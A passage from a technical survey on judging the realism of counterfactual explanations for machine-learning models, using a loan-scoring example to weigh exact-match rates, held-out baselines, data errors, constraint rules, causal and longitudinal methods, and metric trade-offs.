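| Building permits, one Dutch municipality | 577 | 576 | 0.35% |
| Sepsis cases, a Dutch hospital | 782 | 709 | 9% to 19% |
| Loan applications, 2012 log | 4,685 | 3,790 | 19% to 38% |
| Loan applications, 2017 log | 31,413 | 2,087 | at least 93% |

The 2012 and 2017 loan logs come from the same Dutch institution. Both have 36 kinds of step and an average of 35 steps per trace, but the 2017 log has almost seven times as many traces and its data was collected better. A rate of 40% would be about as high as a perfect sampler could reach on the 2012 log, but it would be a bad sign on the 2017 log. These figures are also based only on the order of the steps. If a match also required the same loan amount, the expected scores would be lower.

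A method that copies records scores 100% on every one of these logs. On the bank's data, the perfect sampler scores only 40%, so ranking by exact-match rate would put the copying method ahead, although both return only realistic cases. The rate also does not measure the drawbacks of copying. Asael and colleagues tried replacing unrealistic counterfactuals with the closest record that kept certain fixed features, such as age and sex. No suitable record existed in 10% to 20% of cases. On three datasets, the replacements they found were between 63% and 197% farther away than counterfactuals from a method that built new cases to satisfy explicit rules.

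### What a match and a miss are worth

A match and a miss don't carry equal weight as evidence, and Bayes' rule shows by how much they differ. Suppose we believe that 70% of a method's counterfactuals are realistic. Suppose also that 10% of realistic counterfactuals match a record, along with 0.5% of unrealistic ones. The second rate isn't zero because datasets contain errors, which a later section discusses. All three figures are assumptions, but 10% is close to the result for the profile above. For 2,000 counterfactuals, they imply:

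| | Match | Miss | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Realistic | 140 | 1,260 | 1,400 |
| Unrealistic | 3 | 597 | 600 |
| Total | 143 | 1,857 | 2,000 |

Of the 143 counterfactuals that match, 140 are realistic, so a match raises the probability that a counterfactual is realistic from 70% to about 98%. Of the 1,857 that miss, 1,260 are realistic, so a miss lowers that probability only to about 68%. A miss is weak evidence because most realistic counterfactuals miss, as do nearly all unrealistic ones.

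A miss can be strong evidence that a counterfactual is unrealistic if the dataset covers nearly everything that happens. On the 2017 loan log, at least 93% of new traces should match an existing one. If we use 93% as the match rate for realistic cases and keep the other two assumptions, a miss lowers the probability that the counterfactual is realistic from 70% to about 14%. A real but unusual sequence would still count as suspicious, and an analyst may most want to understand those cases.

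Explicit rules have the opposite strengths to exact matching. Breaking a sound rule is strong evidence that a counterfactual is unrealistic, but obeying one is weak evidence of realism, because an unrealistic counterfactual may easily obey a rule that every record obeys. A rule about the age at which people start work is therefore much more useful for judging D than the lack of a matching record.

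### Coarser data, more matches

The match rate also depends on how finely the bank records each feature. Suppose ages run from 18 to 70, incomes from 0 to 100, debts from 0 to 60 and years in the job from 0 to 40, all in whole numbers. There are about 13.4 million possible combinations, and 10,000 records cover less than 0.1% of them. If the bank groups each feature into bands of ten, only 2,310 combinations remain, with an average of more than four records for each.

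When two profiles fall into the same band, their probabilities add up, so the merged profile is at least as likely to appear in the records as either original. If banding merges ten profiles that each have a probability of 1/100,000, the chance of a match in 10,000 records rises from 9.5% to 63%. If it merges a hundred, a match is almost certain.

Removing a feature merges profiles in the same way, and adding one splits them. A new yes-or-no feature that divides people evenly and is unrelated to the others halves the probability of each profile, so the chance of a match falls from 9.5% to 4.9%. After ten such features, it is about 0.01%, even though the people are just as real and the bank has only recorded more about them.

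Banding also raises the match rate for unrealistic cases. For example, one band might cover ages 18 to 27 and another 0 to 9 years in the job. A 19-year-old who started the job at 10 would then match a 27-year-old who started at 18 if their income and debt bands agreed. If banding raised the match rates in the Bayes example to 60% for realistic cases and 40% for unrealistic ones, a match would raise the probability that a case is realistic from 70% to only 78%.

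Grouping values into bands also removes the guarantee about the model's output. D differs from the refused applicant only in having four years in the job instead of one. Once the bank puts both values in the same band, D matches the applicant's own record, which the model refuses.

A tolerance has similar effects. *SynthEval* (2024), a toolkit for evaluating synthetic data, counts numerical values as equal if they differ by no more than 1/30 of the feature's range. For the bank, that allows a difference of about 3.3 in income and 1.7 years in age. A would then match a 20-year-old who earns 31, owes 12 and has a year in the job. That person scores 31 − 6 + 2 = 27, so the bank would refuse them. *SynthEval* also reports the share of real records that have a synthetic match instead of the share of synthetic records that have a real one. If a hundred counterfactuals all copied the same one of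 the bank's 10,000 distinct customers, the exact-match rate would be 100%, but only 0.01% of the bank's records would have a match.

In the extreme case, the dataset contains every permitted combination of values. Mayne and colleagues used a house-price dataset like this to study counterfactuals that language models write for themselves. It has one row for each combination, including the smallest floor area with the largest number of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors. Any counterfactual that keeps to the permitted values therefore has an exact match, whether or not anyone could build the house. In the Bayes calculation, realistic and unrealistic cases now both match 100% of the time, so a match leaves the probability at 70%.

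Mayne and colleagues didn't use these matches as evidence of realism. But many ordinary datasets have few features and broad categories, so they partly resemble a complete grid, which contains every combination of feature values.

### Comparing with held-out records

The best defence of the exact-match rate accepts all this and concludes that the rate needs a baseline. If a share q of a method's counterfactuals are realistic, and realistic and unrealistic cases match at rates r and u, then the overall rate m is

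$$m=q\,r+(1-q)\,u \qquad\text{so}\qquad q=\frac{m-u}{r-u}$$

In the Bayes example, m was 7.15%, r was 10% and u was 0.5%, which gives q = 70%. If r were 20%, the same m would give q = 34%. An exact-match rate is therefore almost meaningless to someone who doesn't know how often realistic cases match.

The bank can estimate r from real records. It sets some aside, keeps those that the model approves by a narrow margin, say with a score between 30 and 32, and measures what share of them match the records it did not set aside. It uses narrow approvals because methods that look for small changes usually stop near the decision boundary, and people who barely qualify may have rarer or more common profiles than approved customers in general. If 12% of these held-out records match, a match rate of 11% looks reasonable for a method, but a rate of 2% needs explaining.

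This comparison corrects several of the faults. A perfect sampler no longer looks bad for scoring 40%, because the held-out records also score about 40%. Coarse bands raise both scores. If the records contain every combination many times, both scores are 100%, and the researcher can at least see that the measure can't distinguish good samplers from bad ones. The baseline fails when each combination has only one row, as in the house-price data. Setting a row aside then removes its only match, so held-out rows score 0%.

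Research on synthetic data already uses held-out records in this way, but to assess privacy and usually across the whole distribution. Platzer and Reutterer (2021), in *Holdout-Based Fidelity and Privacy Assessment of Mixed-Type Synthetic Data*, argue that exact matches are neither necessary nor sufficient for a privacy leak. Real datasets contain duplicates, so good synthetic data should reproduce some records by chance. Platzer and Reutterer split the real records into two equal halves, train a generator on one and measure which half each synthetic record is closer to. If the generator hasn't copied individuals, about 50% of the synthetic records should be closer to each half. Of the seven generators they tested on four datasets, only synthpop produced records that were clearly too close to its training data.

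The same test would detect a method that copies counterfactuals. Such a method matches 100% of the time on the records it can access, but might match only 12% on an equal number it can't. That gap is evidence of copying, but a copied counterfactual is still a real case, so a score above the baseline doesn't show better or worse realism.

A score equal to the baseline can also mislead. Suppose a method returns a very common approved profile 12% of the time and a 19-year-old with thirty years' service the rest of the time. It scores 12%, the same as the held-out records, although 88% of its output is impossible. It would also score about 12% against records it had never seen, because the common profile would appear there too. In the formula, r is 100% for this method's realistic cases, far above the 12% that the bank measured. The baseline works only if the method's realistic counterfactuals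 match real records as often as the held-out records do.

Counterfactuals probably don't resemble the held-out people used for the baseline, because each one stays close to a particular refused applicant, and refused applicants may be unusual. Suppose that 90% of the held-out people near the boundary are established workers, of whom 20% match a record, and 10% are young workers, of whom 2% match. The baseline is then 18.2%. If most refused applicants are young, a method that gives each of them a perfectly realistic counterfactual will score about 2%, far below a method that turns them all into middle-aged employees.

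The bank could compare young applicants only with young held-out customers, but it would soon have too few records. If 20 of 200 held-out records match, the estimate is 10%, with a margin of error of about four percentage points. If the true rate were 0.35%, as on the building-permit log, 200 held-out traces would produce no match about half the time. *The Inadequacy of Similarity-based Privacy Metrics* (2023) criticises companies that turn comparisons with held-out data into pass-or-fail tests of privacy. Such small samples are another reason not to use comparisons with held-out data as pass-or-fail tests of realism.

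A baseline is more useful for a property that can be checked in cases nobody has recorded. *GNNX-BENCH* (2023), a benchmark of explanations for models that classify graphs, uses one for molecules, whose atoms normally form a single connected piece. It compares the number of connected graphs among the counterfactuals with the number expected from the test set. On the Mutagenicity dataset, one method produced 70 connected graphs where about 233 were expected, and another produced none where about 207 were expected. On a much smaller dataset, the first method produced 9 where 11 were expected, a difference that could easily be chance.

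For the bank, the equivalent check would be to subtract years in the job from age and count the people who would have started work before 16. If almost no held-out customers did but many of a method's counterfactuals would have, the method has a problem. D fails this check, which doesn't require searching for a customer with the same four numbers.

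## When a matching record is still the wrong answer

A computer can confirm that a counterfactual is identical to a record, but not that the record describes a real person or that the applicant could come to match it. The Bayes calculation in the previous section assumed that only 0.5% of unrealistic counterfactuals match a record. That may be reasonable for a file with a few typing errors, but some datasets in this field have more serious problems.

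### Errors that affect many records

A single typing error, such as the 19-year-old with 40 years in the job, does limited harm because few counterfactuals will repeat it. A systematic error is worse because it affects many records in the same way.

The German credit data, used in several of the studies above, contain such an error. According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019), Ulrike Grömping's corrected version of the dataset, the widely used original has "severe errors in the coding information", the key that translates numerical codes into words. One feature combines sex and marital status, and it gives single men and women who are not single the same code, 2, so nobody can tell from that code whether a borrower was a man or a woman.

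The records come from actual loans, so a program that compares codes will find exact matches with real borrowers. But to explain a decision, somebody has to put code 2 into words, and any description that specifies a sex will be wrong for some of those borrowers. A bank also couldn't enforce a rule that the counterfactual must keep the applicant's sex, because a change from code 2 to a code that covers only divorced men could be from a woman to a man or from a single man to a divorced one.

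The loan amounts have a different problem, which the correction can't fix either. An unknown transformation changed the size of the real amounts but preserved their order. A counterfactual can therefore match an amount in the data without matching a sum that anyone is known to have borrowed. An explanation that the applicant should have asked for 1,000 marks less would be equally hard to interpret, because nobody knows how much real money a difference of 1,000 in the data represents.

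### Invented records

In their study of whether explanations help to predict a language model's answers, Mayne and colleagues give an example of what can go wrong when a method changes one feature at a time. The method takes a man in an entry-level position who earns less than $3,000 a month and changes his position to executive, but leaves his pay the same. Mayne and colleagues call the result inconsistent because this combination "does not occur in the natural data distribution".

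But the paper lists this dataset, on employees leaving a company, as synthetic. The lack of low-paid executives is therefore evidence about how IBM, which published the dataset, combined positions with salaries. It is weak evidence about the real world, where the founder of a new company or the director of a small charity may well earn that little. A matching record would be equally weak evidence, since it would show only that the dataset's creators had generated the combination.

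In another example from the same paper, a breast cancer patient in her sixties went through menopause at 40 or later. The method changes only her age, to between 30 and 39, which makes her too young to have reached the menopause her record describes. Even if a hospital's files contained such a patient, the sensible conclusion would be that the record was wrong, so the match would not be a reason to trust the counterfactual.

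A third example comes from the invented dilemmas about self-driving cars. In the altered version of one, a car drives through a pedestrian crossing and kills four women who, according to the description, were inside the car. A reader can reject it because it contradicts itself. Searching for a match would be pointless, because none of the scenarios in the dataset ever happened.

### Old records

The borrowers in the German credit data took out their loans between 1973 and 1975, and one of the features is whether they had a landline. The income data in the study by Mayne and colleagues describe Americans in 1994. Researchers still use both datasets to test new methods.

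An old record is evidence that somebody once had those values, but the values may mean something different now. Suppose that C's record is ten years old and that incomes have risen by 3% a year. C's income of 32 would be equivalent to about 43 today. The counterfactual is still valid, because the bank's model has no term for the date and approves anyone with C's numbers. But a 23-year-old who earns 32 today is poorer, relative to other people, than C was. Some old records may describe cases that are no longer legal, such as a full-time worker whose salary would now be below the minimum wage.

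Old data also make the lack of a match less informative. Someone who delivers meals for an app can't match the occupation in any record from 1994, because the job didn't exist then.

### Correct records of other people

Even a correct, genuine and recent record may be useless to the applicant. Take a 40-year-old who has the same income, debt and time in the job as our 19-year-old, and whom the bank also refuses. Suppose that the bank has real customers with all three of these profiles:

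| Profile | Age | Income | Debt | Years in job | Score | Age at start of job | Can the 40-year-old reach it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| C | 23 | 32 | 6 | 1 | 31 | 22 | No |
| Same age, longer in the job | 40 | 28 | 12 | 4 | 30 | 36 | No |
| Three years later | 43 | 28 | 12 | 4 | 30 | 39 | Yes |

Each of the three profiles is valid, matches a record, and passes a check that people start work at 16 or later. Only the last is reachable, and we have to compare each profile with the applicant to see this. C is 17 years younger than the applicant. The next profile is ordinary for a 40-year-old, but this applicant can't gain three years in the job without also getting three years older. A reachability check for this bank therefore needs two rules about changes: age can't fall, and years in the job can't rise by more than age does.

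Markou, Kalogeraki and Gunopulos (2026) provide evidence in *FCx* that methods based on real records can produce counterfactuals that are mostly impossible to act on. They compared their own method with nine others, including FACE, which finds a path through the records to a real person. On Folktables, a large dataset of US census responses, all of FACE's counterfactuals were valid. Their average local outlier factor was 1.06, close to the ideal of 1, and none counted as an outlier. But only 4% kept the person's age the same or raised it, and the rest required the person to become younger.

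That figure is surprisingly low, because a person chosen at random from the data should be at least as old as the original person about half the time. The set-up of the comparison may have contributed. On two other census datasets, the figures for FACE were 32% and 73%. FACE lets users delete links that make a person younger, which would prevent this failure. Still, the result shows that a good outlier score or a match to a real record is weak evidence that a person could make the change.

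### Rules that people write down

The simplest remedy is to specify which features a counterfactual must not change. For one metric in DFKI's catalogue, researchers list immutable features, such as sex and age, set limits on the values of others, and report the share of counterfactuals that satisfy every constraint.

In the loan example, a check that treats age as immutable accepts D because it leaves the applicant at 19, but D requires having started work at 15. The check rejects the most useful answer, the 22-year-old with four years in the job, even though the applicant will become that person by waiting.

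Markou and colleagues use better rules for age. Age may not fall, and a person who gains a higher level of education must also get older. D passes these rules too, since neither mentions time in the job. The education rule also sets no condition when education falls, so on its own it would allow a 50-year-old with a doctorate to become a 25-year-old with a bachelor's degree.

Their method trains a neural network to generate counterfactuals and penalizes it during training whenever one breaks a rule. They call these rules hard constraints, but a penalty only discourages violations. On the Adult census data, 75% of the counterfactuals obeyed the rule that age may not decrease, and on Folktables 91% did. Discarding every counterfactual with a lower age would raise both figures to 100%, but some people might then be left without one.

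Chemistry has firmer rules. As the previous section described, *GNNX-BENCH* tests whether the atoms in a counterfactual molecule form a single connected piece. On a dataset of molecules tested against HIV, the method RCExplainer produced 8 connected graphs when about 18 were expected, probably because it searches for small changes. On the Mutagenicity dataset, where most of its counterfactuals were also disconnected, it changed an average of only about one bond per molecule. Cutting one bond outside a ring splits a molecule in two, so a counterfactual can score almost perfectly on sparsity and still be disconnected.

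Connectedness is only a partial test. It would accept a graph in which a carbon atom has six ordinary bonds and reject a real salt made of separate ions. Reachability also matters in chemistry, since a stable molecule may be impossible to make from the one in the laboratory.

### Rules that a program finds in the data

Experts will not think of every rule, so Asael and colleagues let a program search for some of them. The rules are denial constraints, which forbid particular combinations of values. A unary constraint applies to one record, such as a rule that no home in Manhattan has ten or more bedrooms. A binary constraint applies to a pair of records. In their tax dataset, for example, two people from the same state who both have children must have the same child exemption. To check a binary constraint, a program has to compare the counterfactual with every relevant record.

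A program called FastADC found the binary constraints, and the researchers wrote the unary ones for two datasets by hand. They then combined the rules with DiCE, which ignores them, in a repeated cycle:

1. DiCE proposes several counterfactuals.
2. For each proposal, a solver finds the nearest case that obeys all the rules and keeps the immutable features fixed.
3. The classifier checks the repaired case.
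4. If the repaired case no longer gets the chosen output, DiCE starts again from there.

If p is DiCE's proposal, R is the set of records and F is the set of immutable features, the repair in step 2 solves

$$\min_{t}\ d(p,t)\quad\text{such that}\quad R\cup\{t\}\ \text{obeys every rule and}\quad t_k=x_k\ \text{for all } k\in F$$

The large one-bedroom flat mentioned earlier shows how the cycle works and where it can go wrong. The original is a Manhattan flat with one bedroom, one bathroom and 679 square feet, and the classifier predicts a price below $1 million. DiCE suggests enlarging it to 1,750 square feet. But one rule says that a flat can't have more bedrooms and more bathrooms than another but less floor space. The proposal breaks this rule because a flat in Brooklyn has three bedrooms, two bathrooms and only 704 square feet, so the solver cuts the proposal to 704 square feet. The predicted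 price falls back below $1 million, and DiCE has to try again.

The final answers include a flat with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 1,568 square feet, and another with four bedrooms and one bathroom. Both look stranger than the large one-bedroom flat that the rules excluded, but they pass because of a loophole. The first flat, for example, doesn't have fewer bathrooms than the one in Brooklyn, so the rule doesn't compare their floor space.

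Repairs usually add little distance from the original. Compared with DiCE alone, the average distance rose by less than 10% on the Adult and tax data and by up to about 31% on a larger census dataset. On New York housing, it fell by 36% to 45%, because DiCE often went further than necessary. Repairs can be slow to compute, however. Even deciding whether any case obeys a given set of unary rules is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for every set. A basic version of the cycle took over five hours on the larger census dataset, but reusing the solver's preparation cut this to about five minutes.

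Asael and colleagues also tested four methods meant to produce plausible counterfactuals, including two that use autoencoders. On the Adult data, every counterfactual with permitted values broke at least one of the six rules, and the four methods averaged 3.5 to 4.1 broken rules. The sample was small, with ten test cases and three to ten counterfactuals per method. These high averages could mean that the counterfactuals were bad or that the rules were too strict. The best way to find out would be to test the rules on new records of real people and count how many each record breaks.

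Rules drawn from data can be too strict. In a small illustrative sample of homes, the paper uses the rule that no home in Manhattan has more than four bedrooms, but some real townhouses there do. The rule treats homes missing from the sample as impossible, just as a researcher might treat a missing match as proof that a case is unrealistic. Asael and colleagues argue that overly specific rules only narrow the choice and never let an invalid case through. That is true of the extra rules, but they can still exclude the best answer.

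Faulty records cause the opposite problem. If the bank's files include the 19-year-old with 40 years in the job, that record breaks the rule that people start work at 16 or later. A program that accepts only rules without exceptions would discard the rule, so one bad record could lead it to accept D. A program that tolerates exceptions would keep the rule, but might also reject rare but real cases. With synthetic data, such as the tax dataset, the rules may describe only the software that produced the records.

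A score of zero violations also depends on which rules the researchers check. On the larger census dataset, FastADC found 2,566 rules, but the researchers used a random sample of 200 to keep the computation manageable. A counterfactual that obeys those 200 may still break some of the others.

Denial constraints can't express every rule concisely either. They compare a feature with a fixed value or with the same feature in another record, so they can't subtract years in the job from age. The bank would need a separate rule for each length of service, such as one that rules out anyone under 20 with four or more years in the job. Covering customers aged 18 or over with up to 40 years in the job would take 38 rules.

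The constraints in these examples also describe states, not changes. To include changes, Asael and colleagues tried a distance on the Adult data that treated moving from farming to a professional occupation as a large step and moving from widowed to never married as an impossible one. Thousands of records contain "never married", but a widow can't return to it. When the solver minimised the usual distance, its repairs averaged 96.5 on the new scale. When it minimised the new distance, that average fell to 5.7. The usual distance stayed at 5.2, so in this test, at least, the solver avoided implausible changes without moving farther from the original records.

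### Causal links

Unlike a list of forbidden combinations, a causal model describes what else changes when a person changes one thing. If the raise in A came from a new employer, the model would reset the 19-year-old's years in the job to zero, no matter how many real customers match A.

Such models are rarely available, so Markou and colleagues try to learn the links from data with the PC algorithm. It tests whether two features are still related when it holds other features constant, removes the link if they aren't, and works out the direction of some of the links that remain. The training of their generator then includes the penalty

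$$\lambda_1\sum_{\text{unlinked pairs}}\text{Cov}(p,q)^2+\lambda_2\sum_{\text{linked pairs}}\max\big(0,\ \theta-\text{Cov}(p,q)\big)^2$$

where Cov(p, q) is the covariance of two features, θ is a minimum for linked pairs, and the two λs set the weights. Adding this penalty raised the share of counterfactuals that obeyed the rule about age and education from 71% to 84% on Folktables, and by about two percentage points on the two other census datasets.

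However, the formula represents a causal graph poorly. Suppose age affects years in the job and years in the job affect income, with no direct link between age and income. Older people will still earn more on average through their years in the job, but the penalty pushes the covariance of age and income towards zero. It also penalizes strong negative links, such as when a higher income leads people to owe less, because any covariance below θ counts as a violation.

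### Changes that people have made

Asemota and Hooker avoid having to specify causes by using longitudinal data, which record the same people at different times. They compare the change that a counterfactual proposes with changes that have already happened. If Δᵢ is the change in person i's features between two dates, the longitudinal distance is

$$L(x,x')=\min_{|I|=s}\ \frac{1}{s}\sum_{i\in I}\big\lVert (x'-x)-\Delta_i\big\rVert$$

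This metric is the average distance from the proposed change to the s most similar past changes. Averaging over several people prevents one unusual history from making a strange proposal look normal.

Suppose that the bank has records for three customers taken three years apart:

| | Age | Income | Debt | Years in job |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Customer 1 | +3 | +2 | −3 | +3 |
| Customer 2 | +3 | +5 | 0 | 0 |
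| Customer 3 | +3 | +1 | −2 | +3 |
| Proposed change to D | 0 | 0 | 0 | +3 |
| Proposed change to the 22-year-old | +3 | 0 | 0 | +3 |

Using L1 and the two most similar customers, the longitudinal distance is 7 for D and 4 for the 22-year-old. Ordinary L1 reverses the order, with D 3 away from the applicant and the 22-year-old 6 away. The past changes reflect that people who stay in a job also get older, even though nobody wrote a rule about it. Asemota and Hooker mention a similar advantage, that their distance can rule out advice to both change profession and spend longer in the current job.

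They first tested the idea on hospital records. A model predicted acute respiratory failure from 1,350 features measured on admission, and the researchers had a second set of measurements from four hours later. DiCE produced ten counterfactuals for each of 229 patients. When it could change any feature, 74% of the counterfactuals changed a feature that had not changed for any patient in the longitudinal data. About half changed a feature that the researchers treated as immutable, such as religion or hospital ward. Fewer than a third of the patients received any counterfactual that the researchers counted as plausible.

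When DiCE could change only vital signs, all its counterfactuals met that standard, but it found them for only 120 of the 229 patients. Even these are doubtful as advice, because patients may not be able to bring about a change that happened to others. A patient's heart rate may have fallen because of a drug, or for no known reason. Similarly, bank customers whose income rose by 5 may have had opportunities that the applicant lacks, and the bank has later records only for people who remained customers.

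The method also needs a specified time horizon. If the bank measures everyone exactly three years apart, every past change includes three more years of age. A keeps the applicant at 19, so it looks less plausible than it should, even though the applicant could get a raise next month. Dividing by the variation in past changes makes this worse. Everyone's age changed by the same amount, so the variation is zero, and replacing that zero with a tiny constant makes A's distance from the past changes enormous.

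For a second test, Asemota and Hooker wanted to use the Adult data, but these contain only one record per person. They therefore simulated how people might change, by letting some swap careers with others of similar education, letting some gain qualifications, and making everyone between one and ten years older. They then compared a search that used the longitudinal distance with an ordinary one, for two income thresholds:

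| | $30,000, ordinary | $30,000, longitudinal | $50,000, ordinary | $50,000, longitudinal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average share of valid counterfactuals | 96% | 90% | 93% | 53% |
| People with no valid counterfactual | 0% | 3% | 2% | 22% |
| Counterfactuals that change an immutable feature | 73% | 0% | 84% | 0% |

The zeros in the last row are weaker evidence than they appear. The simulation never changed race, nationality or marital status, so the longitudinal search had no examples of such changes to imitate. Synthetic histories, like synthetic records, can only confirm their creators' assumptions.

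The people with no valid counterfactual are more informative. One was a 33-year-old Black woman who worked as an executive for the federal government, had never married, and had a predicted income below $50,000. The ordinary search's top suggestion made her white and married and listed her as a "husband", but left her sex as female. Its next suggestion changed her country of birth to Scotland. The longitudinal search proposed a job in transport, but the model still predicted an income below $50,000.

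Asemota and Hooker trace the difficulty to the model, which learned from data in which women and Black people earn less on average. The most accurate answer for this woman may be that no change she could make would alter the prediction. A method that returns the nearest real person with a high predicted income would hide this from her, because it would nearly always find someone.

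## How the metrics trade off against one another

Improving one score often worsens another, partly for mathematical reasons. For example, Asemota and Hooker's search avoided unrealistic changes but found valid counterfactuals for fewer people than the ordinary search did.

### Why realism can't lower the cost

Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci (2020), in *On Counterfactual Explanations under Predictive Multiplicity*, divide methods into two camps. One looks for the nearest input that gets the chosen output. The other looks for the nearest such input that also has data support. If p is the density of the data distribution, the two costs are

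$$c_S=\min_{f(x')=y'} d(x,x') \qquad\qquad c_D=\min_{f(x')=y',\ p(x')>0} d(x,x')$$

Every candidate in the second search is also in the first, so c_D cannot be less than c_S. The same argument applies to any other requirement that removes candidates.

In the loan model, the nearest valid counterfactual under L1 is D, at a distance of 3. If we require people to have started work at 16 or later, the smallest distance rises to 4 (for example, a 20-year-old with four years in the job). If we accept only real records, the nearest is the 22-year-old with four years in the job, at 6. If that customer isn't on file, the nearest is C, at 14.

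The inequality allows for cases where requiring realism adds no distance. Under L1/MAD, the nearest valid counterfactual is A, an ordinary young worker, so the requirement changes nothing. The inequality also compares the best possible counterfactuals, which real searches often miss. That is how Asael and colleagues' repairs could bring DiCE's counterfactuals closer to the original on the New York housing data.

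Pawelczyk and colleagues also state that, with a perfect generative model of the data, the supported counterfactual requires a change less than twice as large as the unrestricted one. This can't hold for every classifier. Suppose one field on the bank's form is 0 for every real applicant, and a faulty model approves anyone who has a 1 there or who earns at least 10 more than our applicant. The smallest valid change has size 1, but the smallest one with data support has size 10.

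### What the extra cost buys

Pawelczyk and colleagues reply that the advice that takes the least effort to follow may stop working. A bank may replace its model while an applicant is still saving, and many models can fit the same data about equally well. They call the extra effort needed to satisfy a second model the "cost of negative surprise".

They tested this on two credit datasets, using two methods that minimise the change and one that searches with a variational autoencoder, a generative model trained on the data. They then checked whether each counterfactual stayed valid under other models of similar accuracy. The autoencoder's counterfactuals required larger changes but stayed valid more often in almost every comparison. The exception was on the HELOC credit data, where they stayed valid slightly less often when the model changed from a random forest to a linear one.

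One refused borrower in the study had made three payments 30 to 59 days late and four over 90 days late. The first minimising method produced a counterfactual with 2.77 payments 30 to 59 days late and −0.13 property loans. The second reduced the payments 30 to 59 days late from three to two, but added two payments 60 to 89 days late, where the borrower had none. The autoencoder removed all the late payments and left most other features almost unchanged. Its profile is the only coherent one of the three, but also the hardest to reach.

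Some of the advantage may come from clearing the threshold by a wider margin. Suppose that the bank retrains its model and each year in the job now adds 1.5 points instead of 2:

| Case | Old score | New score | Still approved? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A (income +6) | 30 | 29.5 | No |
| B (debt −12) | 30 | 29.5 | No |
| C (real record) | 31 | 30.5 | Yes |
| D (years +3) | 30 | 28 | No |
| 22-year-old (real record) | 30 | 28 | No |

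The 22-year-old is a real customer but fails, as D does. C passes because it had a one-point margin. An applicant who had raised their income by 10 would also pass, whether or not the data included anyone like them.

*NICE* includes a similar test on 40 datasets, with a neural network and a random forest. The simplest version of the method returns the nearest real record that the model classifies correctly in the other class. Of the records it chose for the neural network, 94% were also valid for the random forest, compared with 68% of the counterfactuals from a version that changes few features. But DiCE's results support the explanation based on margins. With the random forest as the original model, DiCE ranked worst on average among the ten methods for distance to the five nearest records, yet 76% of its counterfactuals were also valid for the neural network, the third-highest share.

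### Pareto sets and hidden weights

When scores conflict, some candidates are still worse than others in every respect. Suppose again that the nearest approved records are C and the 22-year-old, and measure both distances with L1/MAD:

| Candidate | Distance from applicant | Distance to nearest approved record | Features changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.6 | 1.7 | 1 |
| B | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1 |
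| C | 1.9 | 0 | 3 |
| D | 1.5 | 0.38 | 1 |

One candidate dominates another if it is at least as good on every score and better on at least one. A dominates B because it changes the same number of features and is closer to both the applicant and the data. The Pareto set contains the candidates that no other candidate dominates, here A, C and D.

Being in this set is only a weak reason to choose an explanation. D is in the set because none of the three scores reflects its impossible work history. The set also leaves out B, even though that is the explanation the applicant needs if the bank typed in the debt by mistake.

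The set also depends on which distance is used. Under plain L1, D is 3 from both the applicant and the nearest approved record, while A's distances are 6 and 12. D therefore dominates A, and only C and D remain. Adding scores tends to enlarge the set, since a candidate can stay in it by doing well on just one score.

A Pareto set leaves the final choice open. Most methods make that choice by adding up the scores with weights, for example

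$$w\cdot d(x,x')+(1-w)\cdot \text{nearest}(x')$$

where w is the weight on staying close to the applicant. In the table above, C has the lowest total if w is below about 0.48, D if it is between 0.48 and 0.60, and A if it is higher. With equal weights, D scores 0.94, C 0.95 and A 1.15, so the apparently neutral setting picks the impossible case.

A weighted sum can also rule out a candidate in the Pareto set at every value of w. If D were 0.6 from its nearest record instead of 0.38, it would still be in the Pareto set, but C would beat it at every w up to 0.6, and A would beat it at every w above 0.55.

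### How large the conflict is in practice

*If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations* (Keane, Kenny and colleagues, 2021) shows two counterfactuals for an EEG, a recording of electrical activity in the brain. One is a real recording from the dataset, at an L1 distance of 38.29 from the original. The other comes from Wachter's search and is only 3.88 away. It also changes less of the signal, but it contains a sharp spike, and an outlier detector places it outside the data distribution. Keane and colleagues expect that users would find neither one plausible (the next section looks at users' ratings).

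The four versions of NICE show the same conflict within one algorithm. The first returns the real record unchanged, while the others copy values from it one at a time. At each step, they choose the value that moves the model's score most, relative to what the version is trying to save. For the version that favours proximity, the reward for a step is

$$\text{reward}=\frac{\text{movement of the model's score towards the target}}{\text{distance added}}$$

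The sparsity version leaves out the denominator because each step changes exactly one feature. The plausibility version multiplies the change in the score by the reduction in an autoencoder's reconstruction error.

If C is the nearest record, the proximity version first copies C's income, which raises the applicant's score from 24 points to 28, and then C's debt, which raises it to 31. It never copies C's age, because that would add distance without changing the score. The result is 1.4 from the applicant under L1/MAD, compared with 1.9 for C itself, but it no longer matches a real person, and its distance to the nearest record is 0.5 instead of 0.

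Across the 40 datasets, these were the average ranks among ten methods when the model was a neural network (1 is best):

| Version of NICE | Features changed | Proximity | Reconstruction error | Distance to 5 nearest records |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real record | 5.17 | 5.10 | 3.10 | 1.92 |
| Favours sparsity | 1.42 | 1.86 | 4.07 | 3.86 |
| Favours proximity | 1.67 | 1.72 | 4.15 | 3.92 |
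| Favours plausibility | 3.33 | 3.48 | 3.27 | 2.76 |

Sparsity and proximity hardly conflict with each other, but both conflict with plausibility. The plausibility version of the counterfactual is a compromise, and its reconstruction error is no lower than the real record's, even though it is designed to reduce that error.

In the paper's example from the Adult census data, a 52-year-old saleswoman works 60 hours a week, and the model predicts an income below $50,000. The sparsity and proximity counterfactuals add only a capital gain of $5,178. The plausibility counterfactual also raises her age to 54. The real record has both changes and a 50-hour week.

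Bobek, Bałec and Nalepa (2026), in *Actionable and diverse counterfactual explanations incorporating domain knowledge and plausibility constraints*, measured the effect of a plausibility requirement more directly, by removing it. Their method, DANCE, first learns a graph of which features depend on which others. It then penalises a counterfactual whose features don't fit together:

$$L_{\text{plaus}}=\frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{i\in V}\Big(x'_i-\sum_{p\in \text{Pa}(i)}w_{p\to i}\,x'_p\Big)^2$$

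V is the set of features, Pa(i) is the set of features that feature i depends on, and the weights w give the strength of each link. If the graph links age to years in the job, the formula penalises D for having more years in the job than the age predicts. As written, it also predicts zero for any feature that depends on no others, which penalises large values for no obvious reason.

Across 140 datasets, adding this penalty to DANCE improved plausibility by about 20%, but the counterfactuals changed more features and became less varied, and the model's confidence in them fell by 10%. The share of valid counterfactuals stayed the same, and proximity changed little. The loss of sparsity makes sense because when the method changes one feature, it must also adjust those that depend on it.

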